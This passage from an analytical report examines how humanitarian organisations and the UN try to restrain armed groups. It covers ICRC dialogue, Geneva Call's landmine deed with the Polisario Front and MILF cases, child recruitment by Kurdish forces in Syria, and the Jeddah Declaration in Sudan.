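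The court ruled against it by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence and make the group look more legitimate. It also accepted that the PKK might use negotiations to buy time. The dissenting judges saw no good evidence that teaching people to petition the UN would assist terrorism. Under the ruling, Americans may meet a listed group or speak independently in its favour, but may not provide it with a service.

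It is unclear how much humanitarian training this covers. The statute defines training as teaching a specific skill rather than general knowledge, so a lecture on the Geneva Conventions might be lawful. Showing a drone unit how to check a target before an attack looks much more like teaching a specific skill, even if the purpose is to save civilians. An American organisation that did so would risk breaking the law, with little guidance from the courts.

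JNIM, ISWAP, the Houthis and several Mexican cartels are on the US terrorist list, so the uncertainty affects some of the best-known users of armed drones. In the ICRC's survey, 26% of groups were on a terrorist list in 2025. That figure probably understates the problem, because it counts only lists drawn up by the state where a group operates. A foreign law can still deter an organisation that employs American staff or relies on American donors.

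Some lawmakers have tried to protect humanitarian work. The preamble to a 2017 EU directive on terrorism excludes the humanitarian activities of impartial organisations from its scope, and in 2022 the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. The UN exemption covers funds, goods and services for aid, so it does not settle whether a national prosecutor could treat legal training as support for terrorism.

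A government can also forbid contact, as Colombia has done by barring Geneva Call from dealing with armed groups there. The ICRC is in a stronger position because it has a right to offer its services, though a government may still turn its delegates away. In its research on how fighters learn restraint, the ICRC argues that because outsiders can influence armed groups, states should not make it a crime to work with the groups.

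### Whether dialogue changes conduct

That argument depends on whether the dialogue changes how armed groups behave. The survey shows how often the ICRC talks to groups and on what subjects, but not whether the groups comply. A commander may receive delegates politely for years while his men go on killing prisoners.

The clearest change of conduct that the ICRC credits to dialogue took place in the Central African Republic in early 2021. Violence had displaced more than 276,000 people, and no aid convoy could reach the area without an armed escort. The ICRC refuses such escorts for its own convoys because it wants to keep aid separate from military operations. Ibrahima Tounkara, who ran its office in the town of Bouar, instead negotiated at length with the armed groups for access and guarantees of safety. He presented access as their legal responsibility and offered nothing in return. The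 convoy then carried 135 tons of aid about 400 kilometres in 12 days, without guards.

This is good evidence that talking can work, because conditions before and after were plainly different and the agreement led directly to the journey. But the account comes from the ICRC alone. It also gives 276,000 as both the number of people displaced and the number who received the aid, which would mean about half a kilogram each. More importantly, the groups may have given up little by letting aid into areas where they operated. Their consent does not show whether they would spare a village or call off a profitable attack.

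Prisoner releases are harder to interpret. On 12 November 2026 the Houthi authorities in Sana'a freed 600 people they had detained in connection with the war. The ICRC's *Yemen* (2026) describes the release as unilateral and says the ICRC supported it. The ICRC does not claim to have persuaded the Houthis. Years of dialogue may have helped bring the release about, or the Houthis may have had political reasons and needed the ICRC only to carry it out.

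At the ICRC's invitation, the warring parties in Bosnia formally agreed in May 1992 to respect Common Article 3 and many other rules. They undertook to investigate violations, punish the offenders and guarantee the safety of ICRC staff. Mack concedes that the agreement did little to prevent violations. The war went on for more than three years and included the massacre at Srebrenica. The agreement later proved useful in court, as a confidential report could not have. In 2003 judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relied on it when they convicted Stanislav Galić, a commander in the siege of Sarajevo, of spreading terror among civilians.

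The ICRC has talked to armed groups in Colombia for decades, yet it described 2025 as the worst year for civilians there in a decade. Displacement doubled to 235,000 people, and the number living under lockdowns imposed by armed groups rose by 99%, according to *Armed Conflict Last Year in Colombia Hit Civilians the Hardest* (International Center for Transitional Justice, 2026). Contact alone is not enough to keep civilians safe. But these national totals don't show that dialogue failed, because fighting between the groups and with the state had spread, and nobody knows how much worse the year would have been without the dialogue.

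Comparing groups that talk to the ICRC with groups that do not would also be misleading. The ICRC finds it easiest to engage groups with roots in a community, which may have their own reasons to treat civilians well, so dialogue would look more effective than it is. The ICRC also gives priority to the groups that do the most harm, which would have the opposite effect. To avoid these biases, a researcher would have to follow the same group before and after a private complaint, but only the ICRC and the group know when the complaint was made.

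The ICRC replies that confidentiality does not mean silence. Its delegates talk constantly with the parties, which it says lets them address abuses as they happen, whereas a court could act only afterwards. It sees public campaigning as complementing its own work, and others remain free to publish what they find. The ICRC's *Dialogue with weapon bearers* adds that confidential engagement with armed groups can bring "tangible results". Mack, more cautiously, recommends the ICRC's legal tools as a basis for holding parties to account but accepts that they cannot guarantee respect for the law.

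The reply is convincing about access, because outsiders can see whether a convoy gets through. It is less convincing about how groups fight, because the ICRC asks the public to trust evidence it will not show. Some of this secrecy seems unnecessary, since the ICRC could publish how many allegations it raised with armed groups each year, and how many led to an order, an inquiry or a punishment, without naming the groups. These totals would still rest on the ICRC's own judgement, but they would measure changes in conduct instead of meetings.

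## Geneva Call's deed of commitment against landmines

Geneva Call asks an armed group to make its promise in public and to accept that a breach may become public, whereas the ICRC keeps most of its evidence about armed groups secret. Geneva Call's 2000 deed of commitment on anti-personnel mines is the strongest precedent for armed groups agreeing to give up a weapon altogether.

Mines are cheap, easy to get and deadly, and they can protect a camp without a sentry. By 2005 at least sixty rebel groups in 24 countries had used them, according to an early Geneva Call assessment that Garbino cites in *Understanding the Logic of Rebel Restraint on Landmine Use*. States had already agreed on their own ban, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997.

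### What a group signs

Every group signs the same ten clauses, which Geneva Call drafted.

In Clause 1, the group gives up the use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention and transfer of anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and promises to destroy any it has. The definition covers any device that a person's presence, proximity or contact can set off, whether factory-made or improvised. It therefore includes bombs with tripwires and anti-vehicle mines that explode under a person's weight. The ban does not cover a charge that a fighter detonates by remote control while watching the road.

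Clause 2 requires the group to destroy its stockpile, clear mines, help victims, warn civilians, and cooperate with organisations that do this work. The deed sets no deadline, whereas the Mine Ban Treaty gives a state four years to destroy its stockpile.

Clause 3, on monitoring, requires the group to let Geneva Call and its partner organisations inspect any area where there may be mines, and to give them the information they need. Bongard and Somer (2011), in *Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms*, point out that a group gives this consent when it signs, so Geneva Call does not have to ask again after an allegation. Under the Mine Ban Treaty, member states must approve a compulsory fact-finding mission by majority vote, and by early 2012 they had never sent one. Both men worked for Geneva Call, so their praise for its system calls for some caution, but the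 deed is plainly stricter than the treaty on this point.

Clause 4 obliges the leaders to issue orders to their commanders and fighters, train them, and discipline anyone who disobeys. Without it, the commitment might never reach anyone who wasn't at the signing.

Clause 5 describes the ban as one step towards respecting humanitarian norms in general, which gives Geneva Call an opening to raise other subjects later. Clause 6 repeats the assurance in Common Article 3 that accepting the rules does not change a group's legal status.

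The deed's only penalty is in clause 7, where the group accepts that Geneva Call "may publicize our compliance or non-compliance". According to Bongard and Somer, Geneva Call publicly denounces a signatory only as a last resort, when the group has broken the ban and refuses to put things right. In the remaining clauses, the group agrees to promote the deed to others and accepts that the deed adds to or replaces any earlier declaration it made on mines. The deed takes effect once the Canton of Geneva has received the signed text.

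The Canton of Geneva countersigns the deed and keeps it. The signing ceremony usually takes place in the room in Geneva's City Hall where states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. A rebel leader gets much of the ceremony of a treaty, but the deed does not have a treaty's legal standing.

### Who has signed

Forty-one armed groups had signed the deed by February 2012. They came from Myanmar, Burundi, India, Iraq, Iran, the Philippines, Somalia, Sudan, Turkey and Western Sahara. Nineteen of them were no longer active, because they had joined a government, dissolved or given up fighting.

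*International Conventions and Non-State Actors*, by Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, lists 41 signatories, 17 of them Somali. Thirty-six of the 41 signed when their government had not yet joined the Mine Ban Treaty, so most were not simply copying the state they were fighting.

Colombia and Sri Lanka are missing from the list. Bongard and Somer name the FARC in Colombia and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka as probably the two heaviest users of mines and improvised bombs among armed groups. Geneva Call had been trying to persuade the FARC since 2006, without success.

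### How Geneva Call checks a promise

The deed does not specify the details of monitoring, so Geneva Call devised a system that combines reports by the signatories, information from third parties and visits by its own staff.

Since 2004 Geneva Call has given signatories a standard reporting form that covers suspected breaches, orders issued, stockpiles and clearance work. By early 2012, 38 of the 41 signatories had reported in some way, and the other three had dissolved soon after signing. States did about as well with their first reports under the Mine Ban Treaty, but in some years barely half of them sent the annual update. This comparison slightly favors the armed groups, because they had no annual deadline. Their reports ranged from detailed to scanty, and Geneva Call had trouble getting exact stockpile figures from several groups.

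Third parties can catch what a group leaves out. These include clearance organisations, ceasefire monitors, journalists and, above all, Landmine Monitor, a project of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Local newspapers often misreport the type of device or how it went off, and those details determine whether anyone has broken the deed, so Geneva Call has trained journalists in some countries. Other witnesses know more but keep quiet to protect their sources or their access. By early 2012 Geneva Call had asked six signatories to explain allegations against them. All six answered, four after an internal investigation.

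Geneva Call's staff had visited 29 of the 41 signatories, mostly for routine follow-up, and no signatory had turned them away. Seven of the other twelve had dissolved shortly after signing. Staff could not reach the remaining five because the governments concerned refused access.

Verification missions, which investigate alleged breaches, are much rarer. Geneva Call carried out three in its first twelve years, two in the Philippines and one in Puntland, a region of north-east Somalia whose authorities signed in 2002. In November 2006 UN experts monitoring the arms embargo reported that Ethiopia had sent Puntland 180 anti-personnel mines and 340 landmines of unspecified type. Both governments denied it, and the UN experts did not reply when Geneva Call asked for their evidence. In July 2007 Puntland's military commander let a Geneva Call team inspect weapons stores in several of the camps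 named in the UN report. The team found twelve anti-vehicle mines, a lot of dangerous old ammunition, and the 48 anti-personnel mines that Puntland had declared three years before, but no sign of a delivery from Ethiopia.

In 2008 the British clearance organisation MAG destroyed the 48 mines that Puntland had declared. MAG and a local partner later destroyed another 460. Bongard and Somer do not explain where these came from. The additional mines may have been forgotten in old stores, but their number suggests that the inspectors had seen only part of what Puntland held. Bongard and Somer concede that it is hard to know whether a group has declared everything.

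### The Polisario Front's 20,493 mines

The Polisario Front, which wants independence for Western Sahara, fought Morocco until a ceasefire in 1991 and signed the deed in November 2005. Geneva Call's president told VOA that the Moroccan army had laid an estimated seven million mines along the walls that divide the territory. Polisario's officials said they had lifted their own mines from Moroccan minefields. The group's stocks included mines made in eleven countries, according to Landmine Monitor's *Western Sahara*.

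Polisario's early figures for its mine stockpile were unreliable. In 2002 it said it had no stockpile apart from 1,606 disarmed mines on show in a military museum. In January 2006, two months after Polisario signed the deed, its chief engineer put the stockpile at more than 10,000 anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. Both statements appear on the blog Sahara Panorama (2010), which seems to repeat a Landmine Monitor report. Polisario may have misled the researchers in 2002 or not counted its mines, but it gave the fuller answer after signing.

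Polisario then publicly destroyed 3,316 mines from its stockpile in February 2006, 3,321 a year later and 2,000 in May 2008. Landmine Monitor reported that the first two batches included 284 anti-vehicle mines, which would not have counted towards the promise. Geneva Call asked for an explanation, and Polisario replied that they were MK1 anti-personnel mines, not K1 anti-vehicle mines.

The Polisario Front's fourth stockpile destruction, in February 2011, brought the total to 10,148 mines destroyed, according to Geneva Call's *The Polisario Front continues the destruction of its landmine stocks* (2011). MINURSO, the UN mission in Western Sahara, separately recorded the 1,506 mines destroyed that day in *Anti Personnel mines stockpile destruction 2011, Tifariti, Western Sahara* (2011).

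By the chief engineer's estimate, Polisario had now destroyed almost all its mines, but in June 2014 it declared that it still had 10,485 anti-personnel mines, all of which it said it had captured from the Moroccan army. Three years later, after a discussion with Geneva Call, it announced that it would destroy all its remaining mines. Geneva Call's *Western Sahara* (2017) records that UN military observers and clearance specialists were present when Polisario destroyed 2,446 mines in November 2017. Polisario carried out its eighth and last destruction, of 2,485 mines, on 6 January 2019, which brought the total to 20,493. Geneva Call's *Final destruction of 2,485 stockpiled anti-personnel mines in Western Sahara* (2019) announced that Polisario had met all its obligations under the deed.

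Polisario's figures are fairly consistent. It destroyed 10,345 mines between 2011 and 2019, within 140 of the number it had declared in 2014, and outsiders watched several of the explosions. Nobody can rule out a hidden store, and Polisario could presumably dig up more mines from the many still in the ground along the walls.

Polisario took just over 13 years to destroy its stockpiled mines, more than three times as long as the Mine Ban Treaty allows a state. It showed that an armed group will destroy a large stockpile under outside observation, but it did this entirely under the ceasefire, when it did not have to fight a war without its mines.

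### The Moro Islamic Liberation Front

The Moro Islamic Liberation Front signed the deed in March 2000, at the height of its conflict with the government. It wanted independence, and later autonomy, for the Muslim Moro people of Mindanao in the southern Philippines. Its leader, Murad Ebrahim, later said that his fighters had used mines to defend their camps and that some commanders had seen no need to sign. "If we continued to use landmines, our people suffer," he explained, in an interview that Hickey and Schladt reproduce in a teaching case for the ICRC.

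In 2000 and 2001 the Philippine army accused the group of planting improvised mines around its camps. The group suggested that unexploded army munitions were to blame and asked for an independent investigation. Geneva Call sent a mission in April 2002, but the government, citing security, would not let the mission's foreign members, including the technical experts, visit the sites.

The Moro group admitted to the mission that it used bombs that go off when someone pulls a string. According to Geneva Academy's *From Words to Deeds* (2022), the group had misunderstood what the deed meant by "command detonation". It believed these bombs were allowed because it placed them in no-man's-land and warned civilians to stay away. The mission disagreed, because once the fighters withdraw and leave the string behind, anyone who walks into it can set off the bomb. The group agreed to stop using such devices.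 Geneva Call reworded the deed to clarify this, and on 7 April 2002 the group became the first to sign the new version.

In 2008 the Philippine Supreme Court struck down a territorial agreement between the two sides, and heavy fighting resumed. From August to October the press carried reports, most of them from the army and the police, that the group was laying mines again. Geneva Call obtained details from the government and raised each incident with the group, which denied some and said the deed did not prohibit the weapons used in others. Most civilians had fled the area, so there were few other people to ask.

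Geneva Call decided to investigate on site. The group agreed quickly and publicly. The government also approved, but gave final clearance only after both sides had suspended military operations in July 2009. The team worked in Mindanao from 17 to 26 November, more than a year after the first allegations. Geneva Call led the team, which included a Belgian professor of international law and a weapons specialist from MAG. They visited the sites, interviewed witnesses and examined recovered devices.

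The team had to establish whether anyone had used anti-personnel mines, whether the Moro group was responsible, and whether its commanders knew or should have known. It found mine use in two incidents and probable use in a third. Some of the other devices were remote-controlled, so the deed permitted them. The team could not reach a firm conclusion on responsibility because several armed groups had been active in the same places, but it thought forces associated with the Moro group were likely to have been involved in one incident. Geneva Call's *Investigation in the Philippines finds evidence of AP mine use* (2010) quotes the organisation's president as hoping that future inquiries would move faster, to protect the quality of the evidence.

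Both sides accepted the report without much enthusiasm. A Philippine diplomat said the army wanted firmer conclusions, while the Moro group was disappointed that the team had not cleared it. The team had also recommended that the group explain the ban better to its fighters. In June 2010 the group's general staff wrote the deed into its code of conduct through General Order No. 3, and Geneva Call helped spread the order among the ranks. The 2014 peace agreement committed the government and the group to uphold the deed. The Philippine News Agency (2022) reported that the group renewed its pledge in April 2022, by which time its chairman was also chief minister of the region.

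The inquiries in Mindanao were rather good at changing conduct, though poor at assigning blame. The 2002 mission led the group to renounce a weapon it had thought lawful, and the 2009 mission led to a standing order. But much of the published account comes from one person, Chris Rush of Geneva Call. He wrote the case study in Bongard and Somer's article and the Geneva Academy report, and Hickey and Schladt's material quotes him.

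The pledge also did not bind other groups nearby. In 2016 clearance organisations condemned the Bangsamoro Islamic Freedom Fighters, another armed group in Mindanao, for using bombs that their victims set off.

### The record in figures

The totals for all signatories come mostly from Geneva Call, directly or through researchers. The most recent count of groups it has engaged is in the Geneva Academy's report, on which Geneva Call was a partner. An earlier one is in Konaev and Fazal (2018), *Can International Humanitarian Law Restrain Armed Groups?*

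| What | Figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups Geneva Call had engaged | Over 100, in 25 countries | 2018 | Konaev and Fazal |
| Groups Geneva Call had engaged | More than 150 | August 2022 | Geneva Academy |
| Groups that had signed the mine deed | 41 | February 2012 | Bongard and Somer |
| Groups that had signed the mine deed | 50 | End of 2014 | Gleditsch and colleagues, from Geneva Call's website |
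| Cases with conclusive evidence of a breach | 1 | February 2012 | Bongard and Somer |
| Stockpiled mines destroyed, all signatories | Over 20,000 | February 2012 | Bongard and Somer |
| Stockpiled mines destroyed, Polisario alone | 20,493 | January 2019 | Geneva Call |

Geneva Call talks to some armed groups only about subjects other than landmines, so dividing the number of signatories by the number of groups engaged would not give a success rate for the deed. About half of the mines that signatories had destroyed by 2012 were the Polisario Front's.

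The single breach is presumably the Moro group's string-pulled bombs, since the 2009 mission did not find the group in violation. One breach among 41 signatories is a very good record, but Geneva Call had carried out only three verification missions and had never visited twelve of the signatories, so it may have missed some breaches.

### Whether the deed caused the compliance

Even if every signatory complied, that would not prove that the deed caused them to comply. Gleditsch and colleagues set out the problem in a simple model. A signatory weighs the military advantage it gives up by fighting without mines, *w*, against what it would lose if monitors caught it cheating, *c*. It complies when *c* is greater than *w*.

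The rival explanations of the record fit into this comparison. If the deed changed behaviour, it did so by raising *c*, because signatories face inspectors and have made a public promise. If the signatories had little use for mines, *w* was low from the start and they would have behaved the same way without signing. If they were seeking legitimacy or a state of their own, *c* was already high before they signed. Gleditsch and colleagues take this last point from Hyeran Jo, a political scientist who studies why rebels obey the law.

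Some groups had little to give up by signing. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement signed in October 2001, but Bongard told the researchers that it had already stopped using mines, so the deed cannot have caused it to stop. The FARC never signed the deed but began removing mines in 2015 as part of a peace process.

Konaev and Fazal found that secessionist groups with strong forces were almost 60% more likely to sign the deed than weak secessionist groups. They were also more likely to sign than groups that did not want a separate state. Secessionists have a reason to sign because they need other governments to recognise their state, and respecting the laws of war is a way to look like a future government. Fazal had made the same argument about the laws of war in general in *Rebellion, War Aims & the Laws of War* (2017). But only a group with enough troops and better weapons can do without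 mines.

Konaev and Fazal say that armed groups that sign the deed hoping for recognition "will almost certainly be disappointed". Signatories do get help with clearing mines, a better reputation at home and perhaps a stronger position in negotiations with the government.

Monitoring can also make armed groups more willing to sign. The Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia declined because the government would not allow verification missions, and the group feared it could never disprove a false accusation without them. The Moro group had also asked for an independent inquiry when the army accused it.

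Gleditsch and colleagues come closest to testing the deed's effect. They studied pairs of governments and armed groups in countries where Geneva Call was working, and recorded for each year up to 2009 whether the group had signed the deed and whether it used mines or other improvised explosives. Their analysis of the groups' conduct has 266 observations, each covering one pair in one year. A simple comparison showed no difference between signatories and the rest (the coefficient for signing was 0.042, with a standard error of 0.305).

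They then jointly estimated whether the government joined the Mine Ban Treaty, whether the group signed the deed, and whether the group used mines. This allows for hidden factors that affect both signing and conduct. The coefficient became −1.015 (standard error 0.466), a statistically significant reduction in mine use.

The two results differ because of who signs. The second model suggests that signatories were, for reasons the data do not capture, more inclined than other groups to use mines. This is plausible because Geneva Call mostly approaches groups that have used them, though a sceptic would expect the reverse. A simple analysis hides the improvement because it compares former users with groups that may never have had much interest in mines. Among governments, by contrast, joining the treaty seemed to reduce mine use, but the effect disappeared once the model accounted for the greater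 likelihood that states not using mines would join.

This finding is encouraging for the deed, but it comes from one study of a small number of groups and appears only in the more complicated model, so it depends on that model's assumptions. The measure of conduct is also crude because it counts remote-controlled bombs, which the deed permits. A group that switched from mines to these bombs would appear to have broken its promise.

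Garbino's work suggests that no single explanation covers every group. *Rebels against mines?* compares three rebel groups in the Philippines and finds that those that wanted legitimacy more showed more restraint with mines. His doctoral thesis, which adds Colombia, finds a wider mix of causes, including civilian support, the group's identity and practical limits. Swedish Defence University's *Doctoral thesis sheds new light on restraint in war* (2026) reports that restraint may begin as a calculation or a legal promise and become part of a group's training and routine, until fighters no longer see it as a choice.

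The Moro case fits that description well. By Rush's account, the group already favoured a ban before it signed but had no way to make it formal, so its motive predated the deed. The deed provided a precise definition, checks by outsiders and, in time, an order that every fighter was supposed to know. The likeliest reading of all the evidence is that groups sign because they want legitimacy and can do without the weapon, and that the deed then makes them follow the ban more closely than they would have on their own.

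### Why mines were easier to give up

The deed has succeeded partly because a mine is a physical object that a group can hand over and blow up in front of witnesses. When a mine goes off, it leaves fragments, a crater and often a casualty. Bongard and Somer therefore consider use easier to detect than purchase or manufacture, since mines are small and many groups can make their own. It is harder to establish what type of device exploded and who laid it, as the Mindanao team discovered.

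Unlike software, mines can also be usefully counted. Geneva Call could compare the 48 mines in a Puntland store with the 48 on the list, and track Polisario's progress from one destruction to the next. The 460 extra mines in Puntland show the limits of counting, but the counts gave both the group and its critics definite figures to argue about.

By 2000 mines also carried a stigma. The deed's preamble refers to the Mine Ban Treaty, which 162 states had joined by the end of 2014 (several European states have since left it). A rebel leader who signed the deed could therefore say he followed the same rule as most of the world's armies, and in many cases a stricter one than the government he was fighting.

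The danger to a group's own side also mattered. Mines stay in the ground after the fighters move on, and the people who then walk there are often the group's supporters or its own men. Murad said this was why he overruled commanders who had doubts. But groups are not always persuaded by this argument. Garbino found that Colombian guerrillas laid more mines where civilians supported them most, though they laid them farther from homes in places where the community was well organised.

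Finally, groups that gave up mines had a substitute, because the deed does not ban explosives that a fighter sets off himself. A group can still defend a road or a camp this way if it has someone to keep watch. This was apparently not enough for groups that depended on mines to hold ground. In the study by Gleditsch and colleagues, groups that controlled territory were much less likely to sign, while those with more troops were more likely to.

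## Broken promises: child soldiers in north-east Syria and civilian protection in Sudan

Commanders have to keep a promise about conduct every day, usually during a war that gives them reasons to break it. An armed group can't reuse a mine it has destroyed, but a boy it sends home can be back at a checkpoint a month later. Many rules on AI-enabled weapons would also govern conduct, since they would cover when and how a group may use a drone it already owns. Kurdish forces in Syria made a promise about child soldiers in 2014 and partly kept it. In Sudan, both sides made a promise about protecting civilians in 2023, but it changed very little.

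### The Kurdish pledge on children

The People's Protection Units (YPG) and their women's branch, the YPJ, became the main military force in Syria's Kurdish areas after most government troops withdrew in 2012. Geneva Call's *Syrian Kurdish armed non-state actor commits to ban anti-personnel mines* records that they signed its deeds on mines and sexual violence on 5 June 2014, and that its delegation raised child soldiers on the same visit. Geneva Call's *Syria* reports that a month later the Kurdish forces released 149 children and signed the deed on children.

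Geneva Call launched this deed in 2010, with much the same requirements for orders, monitoring and publicity as the mine deed. A signatory promises never to use anyone under 18 in hostilities, never to recruit children, even volunteers, and to treat a recruit as a child if his age is in doubt. The deed is less strict on some other matters. For example, a group need only "endeavour" to avoid using schools for military purposes.

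The deed also allows reservations, which are exceptions a group makes when it signs. The Kurdish forces used one to create a "non-combatant category" for 16- and 17-year-olds, who could join but could not fight, spy, stand guard or carry supplies to fighters. Geneva Call makes the final decision on reservations. Under the deed, an exception must at least meet the standard that a UN treaty on children in armed conflict sets for states, which can accept volunteers at 16. But the same treaty says that armed groups should not recruit anyone under 18, and Human Rights Watch criticised the exception for this reason. The exception probably made it easier for the Kurdish forces to sign, but it also made breaches harder to prove, because an inspector who found a 16-year-old in uniform now had to find out what her duties were.

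Keeping children out was harder than releasing them. NDTV's *Syrian Kurds demobilise 149 child soldiers* reported that up to 100 more might still be in the ranks, cut off in an area that Islamic State was attacking. The 149 went to four centres for basic schooling. Geneva Call visited the centres and found that many of the children could not safely go home because of fighting, poverty, closed schools or violence in the family. Some boys visited their relatives and then tried to rejoin a local unit. Dozens of other children had tried to enlist as Islamic State advanced.

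### What outsiders found

A year after the signing, Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2015) listed 59 children who had allegedly joined the YPG or YPJ since July 2014, ten of them under 15. Researchers confirmed seven cases by speaking to relatives. One father said YPJ members had taken his 14-year-old daughter from school, and that he found out only when a commander phoned. Recruiting a child under 15 is a war crime whether or not the group has signed a commitment against it.

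The YPG answered within two weeks. It admitted "some individual cases" and said it had released another 43 children. It also said it had expelled three officers and demoted four for accepting children, though it gave no names or dates. In July it issued a circular forbidding recruiters to take anyone under 18. The group evidently felt it had to answer critics who held it to the deed.

Recruitment continued nonetheless. VOA (2019) reports that the UN found 224 cases of child recruitment by the YPG and YPJ in 2017.

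Geneva Call made a monitoring visit that year and in April and May 2018 presented the Kurdish leaders with a confidential report on confirmed and alleged violations. According to Geneva Call's *Syria* (2018), the leaders admitted a number of them. They promised internal investigations and an office where families could complain, and limited the non-combatant category to 17-year-olds. Geneva Call's public statement welcomed these measures but gave no figures for the violations. Geneva Call used its only penalty, publicity, about as gently as it could. This kept the dialogue open and won an admission, but the public statement alone didn't show how serious the problem was.

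### What the UN's list adds

The UN Secretary-General reports to the Security Council every year on six "grave violations" against children. These are recruitment and use, killing and maiming, sexual violence, abduction, attacks on schools and hospitals, and the denial of humanitarian access. Any of the first five can put a party on a public list annexed to the report. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Reports Record Violations of Children in Conflict* (2026) counts 67 armed groups and the forces of eight governments on the 2026 list.

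Unlike a deed, a UN listing does not require the group's consent. UN staff in the country verify each case, and the report attributes cases to parties by name, whereas Geneva Call kept its findings on the YPG private. Listing also gives a group a reason to comply, because it can come off the list by negotiating an action plan with the UN, with concrete steps and deadlines, and carrying it out. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines completed its plan and came off the list in 2017, after releasing almost 1,900 children.

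The Security Council can back the list with sanctions, but listing does not trigger them automatically, and many armed groups have no assets abroad to freeze. Politics can also weaken the list. In 2016 the Secretary-General removed the Saudi-led coalition in Yemen from it after coalition members threatened to cut their funding to the UN. An armed group could fairly conclude that the UN does not treat everyone alike.

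The UN first listed the YPG and YPJ in 2014. By 2019 they belonged to the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a larger alliance that the United States supported against Islamic State. On 29 June that year the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, signed an action plan in Geneva. According to the United Nations' *Syrian Democratic Forces sign action plan* (2019), the SDF agreed to stop recruiting children, find and separate those already in its ranks, and discipline those responsible. Because the plan covered the whole alliance, the YPG could not comply by passing children to another unit under the same command.

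### Whether recruitment fell

In November 2023 the UN and the SDF agreed an eight-point road map to revive the plan. It included reissuing the order against recruiting children and restarting the complaints system, which had presumably lapsed. The SDF later told the UN that age checks at its recruitment centres had kept out more than 850 children.

The table shows how many child recruits the UN verified. The figure for 2014 comes from Human Rights Watch and the one for 2017 from VOA. The others come from the United Nations' *Children and armed conflict in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) and the annual reports for 2024 and 2025.

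| Period | Children recruited | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 24 | YPG and YPJ |
| 2017 | 224 | YPG and YPJ |
| October 2022 to December 2023 | 320 | SDF, including YPG and YPJ |
| 2024 | 143 | SDF, all by YPG and YPJ |
| 2025 | 135 | SDF, 126 of them by YPG and YPJ |

The 2014 figure is too low. The Kurdish forces released 149 children that summer, six times the number of recruits the UN verified in the whole year. The jump to 224 may therefore reflect better monitoring as well as more recruitment.

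The later figures are more comparable, and they suggest real improvement. Recruitment averaged about 21 children a month in the 15 months to December 2023. It fell to about 12 a month in 2024, just after the road map, and stayed near that level in 2025, about 40% below the 2017 rate. The UN partly credits the action plan, but also says that poor access to conflict areas led to underreporting across Syria.

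One of the UN's comparisons is unreliable. In its report on Syria, the UN says that recruitment by the SDF fell from 874 in the previous reporting period to 534. Elsewhere in the report, 534 is the number of all grave violations by the SDF, and the figure for recruitment is 463. The fall may be larger than the UN claimed, or the 874 may also include other violations.

Children could also reach the SDF through the Revolutionary Youth Movement, a group linked to the Kurdistan Workers' Party that the EU's asylum agency, EUAA, describes as the SDF's main recruiter of child soldiers. The UN counts this movement separately, attributing 40 recruits to it in 2024 and eight in 2025, and has repeatedly urged it to stop. A commander who wanted to look compliant could improve his own figures by letting such an organisation recruit for him.

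The SDF's record on schools got worse. The United Nations' *Secretary General Annual Report on Children and Armed Conflict Covering 2024* (2025) attributed 13 cases of military use of schools and hospitals to the SDF. A year later, the United Nations (2026) attributed 27. The action plan dealt with recruitment, and the deed's wording on schools is weak, so the SDF's better conduct on recruitment did not carry over to schools.

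After twelve years the YPG and YPJ are still on the list, as Watchlist's *Syria* confirms. In January 2026 the SDF agreed to join the Syrian government's forces. EUAA reports that the UN refugee agency expects recruitment to have stopped in the areas the government retook. But the youth movement was reportedly still present in Hasaka in May.

Mergers like this are a problem for any pledge. When the groups of the Syrian National Army, a rival opposition alliance, formally dissolved in January 2025, the deeds and declarations they had signed with Geneva Call became void. The UN's list still names the alliance's former factions, but now as part of the government's forces, so their listing has become the government's problem.

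Listing does not work everywhere, though. The Houthis in Yemen signed an action plan in 2022, but the number of their child recruits that the UN verified rose from 85 in 2024 to 127 in 2025. The UN warns that the count is too low because the Houthis restrict access.

### The Jeddah Declaration

Sudan's war began in April 2023 as a struggle between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary force that grew out of the Janjaweed militias of Darfur. The RSF had been part of the state, but when it turned against the army it became one of the best-equipped armed groups in the world.

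On 11 May 2023, less than a month into the fighting, both sides signed the Jeddah Declaration after talks hosted by Saudi Arabia and the United States. They promised to distinguish civilians from fighters, take precautions to protect civilians, and avoid attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. They also promised to let civilians leave besieged areas, keep out of hospitals and homes, allow aid through, and stop looting and recruiting children. International humanitarian law already required most of this. The declaration included a clause, similar to one in Common Article 3, that signing would not affect either side's legal or political status.

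The declaration did not set up a monitoring body, specify a complaints procedure or provide any consequence for a breach. Nine days later the two sides agreed a week-long truce, this time with a monitoring committee of Saudi and American representatives and delegates from each side. Both sides broke the truce. At the end of May the army suspended its part in the talks, and the hosts suspended them soon afterwards, so the committee had no real chance to work.

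The talks resumed that autumn and collapsed again in December. By then the army was insisting that the RSF first leave the houses it had occupied in Khartoum, as the declaration required. The demand was legitimate, but the army was also using a document meant to protect civilians as a reason to refuse to negotiate.

### What followed in Sudan

No one has published a full count of breaches. The UN's figures on children are a partial measure, because they cover several acts the parties had promised not to commit.

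| Verified by the UN | RSF, 2024 | RSF, 2025 | Army, 2024 | Army, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children killed or maimed | 510 | 740 | 409 | 277 |
| Children subjected to sexual violence | 54 | 161 | 2 | 16 |
| Attacks on schools and hospitals | 71 | 73 | 31 | 21 |
| Children abducted | 56 | 126 | 0 | 4 |
| Children recruited | 16 | 28 | 0 | 31 |
| Incidents of aid being denied | 18 | 32 | 16 | 7 |

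Some of the rise in deaths and injuries attributed to the RSF probably comes from better attribution, since the UN could not identify who was responsible for 813 child casualties in 2024, compared with only 176 in 2025. The rise in sexual violence and abduction is harder to explain this way. The real figures for both years must be far higher, because UN staff could reach so little of Darfur.

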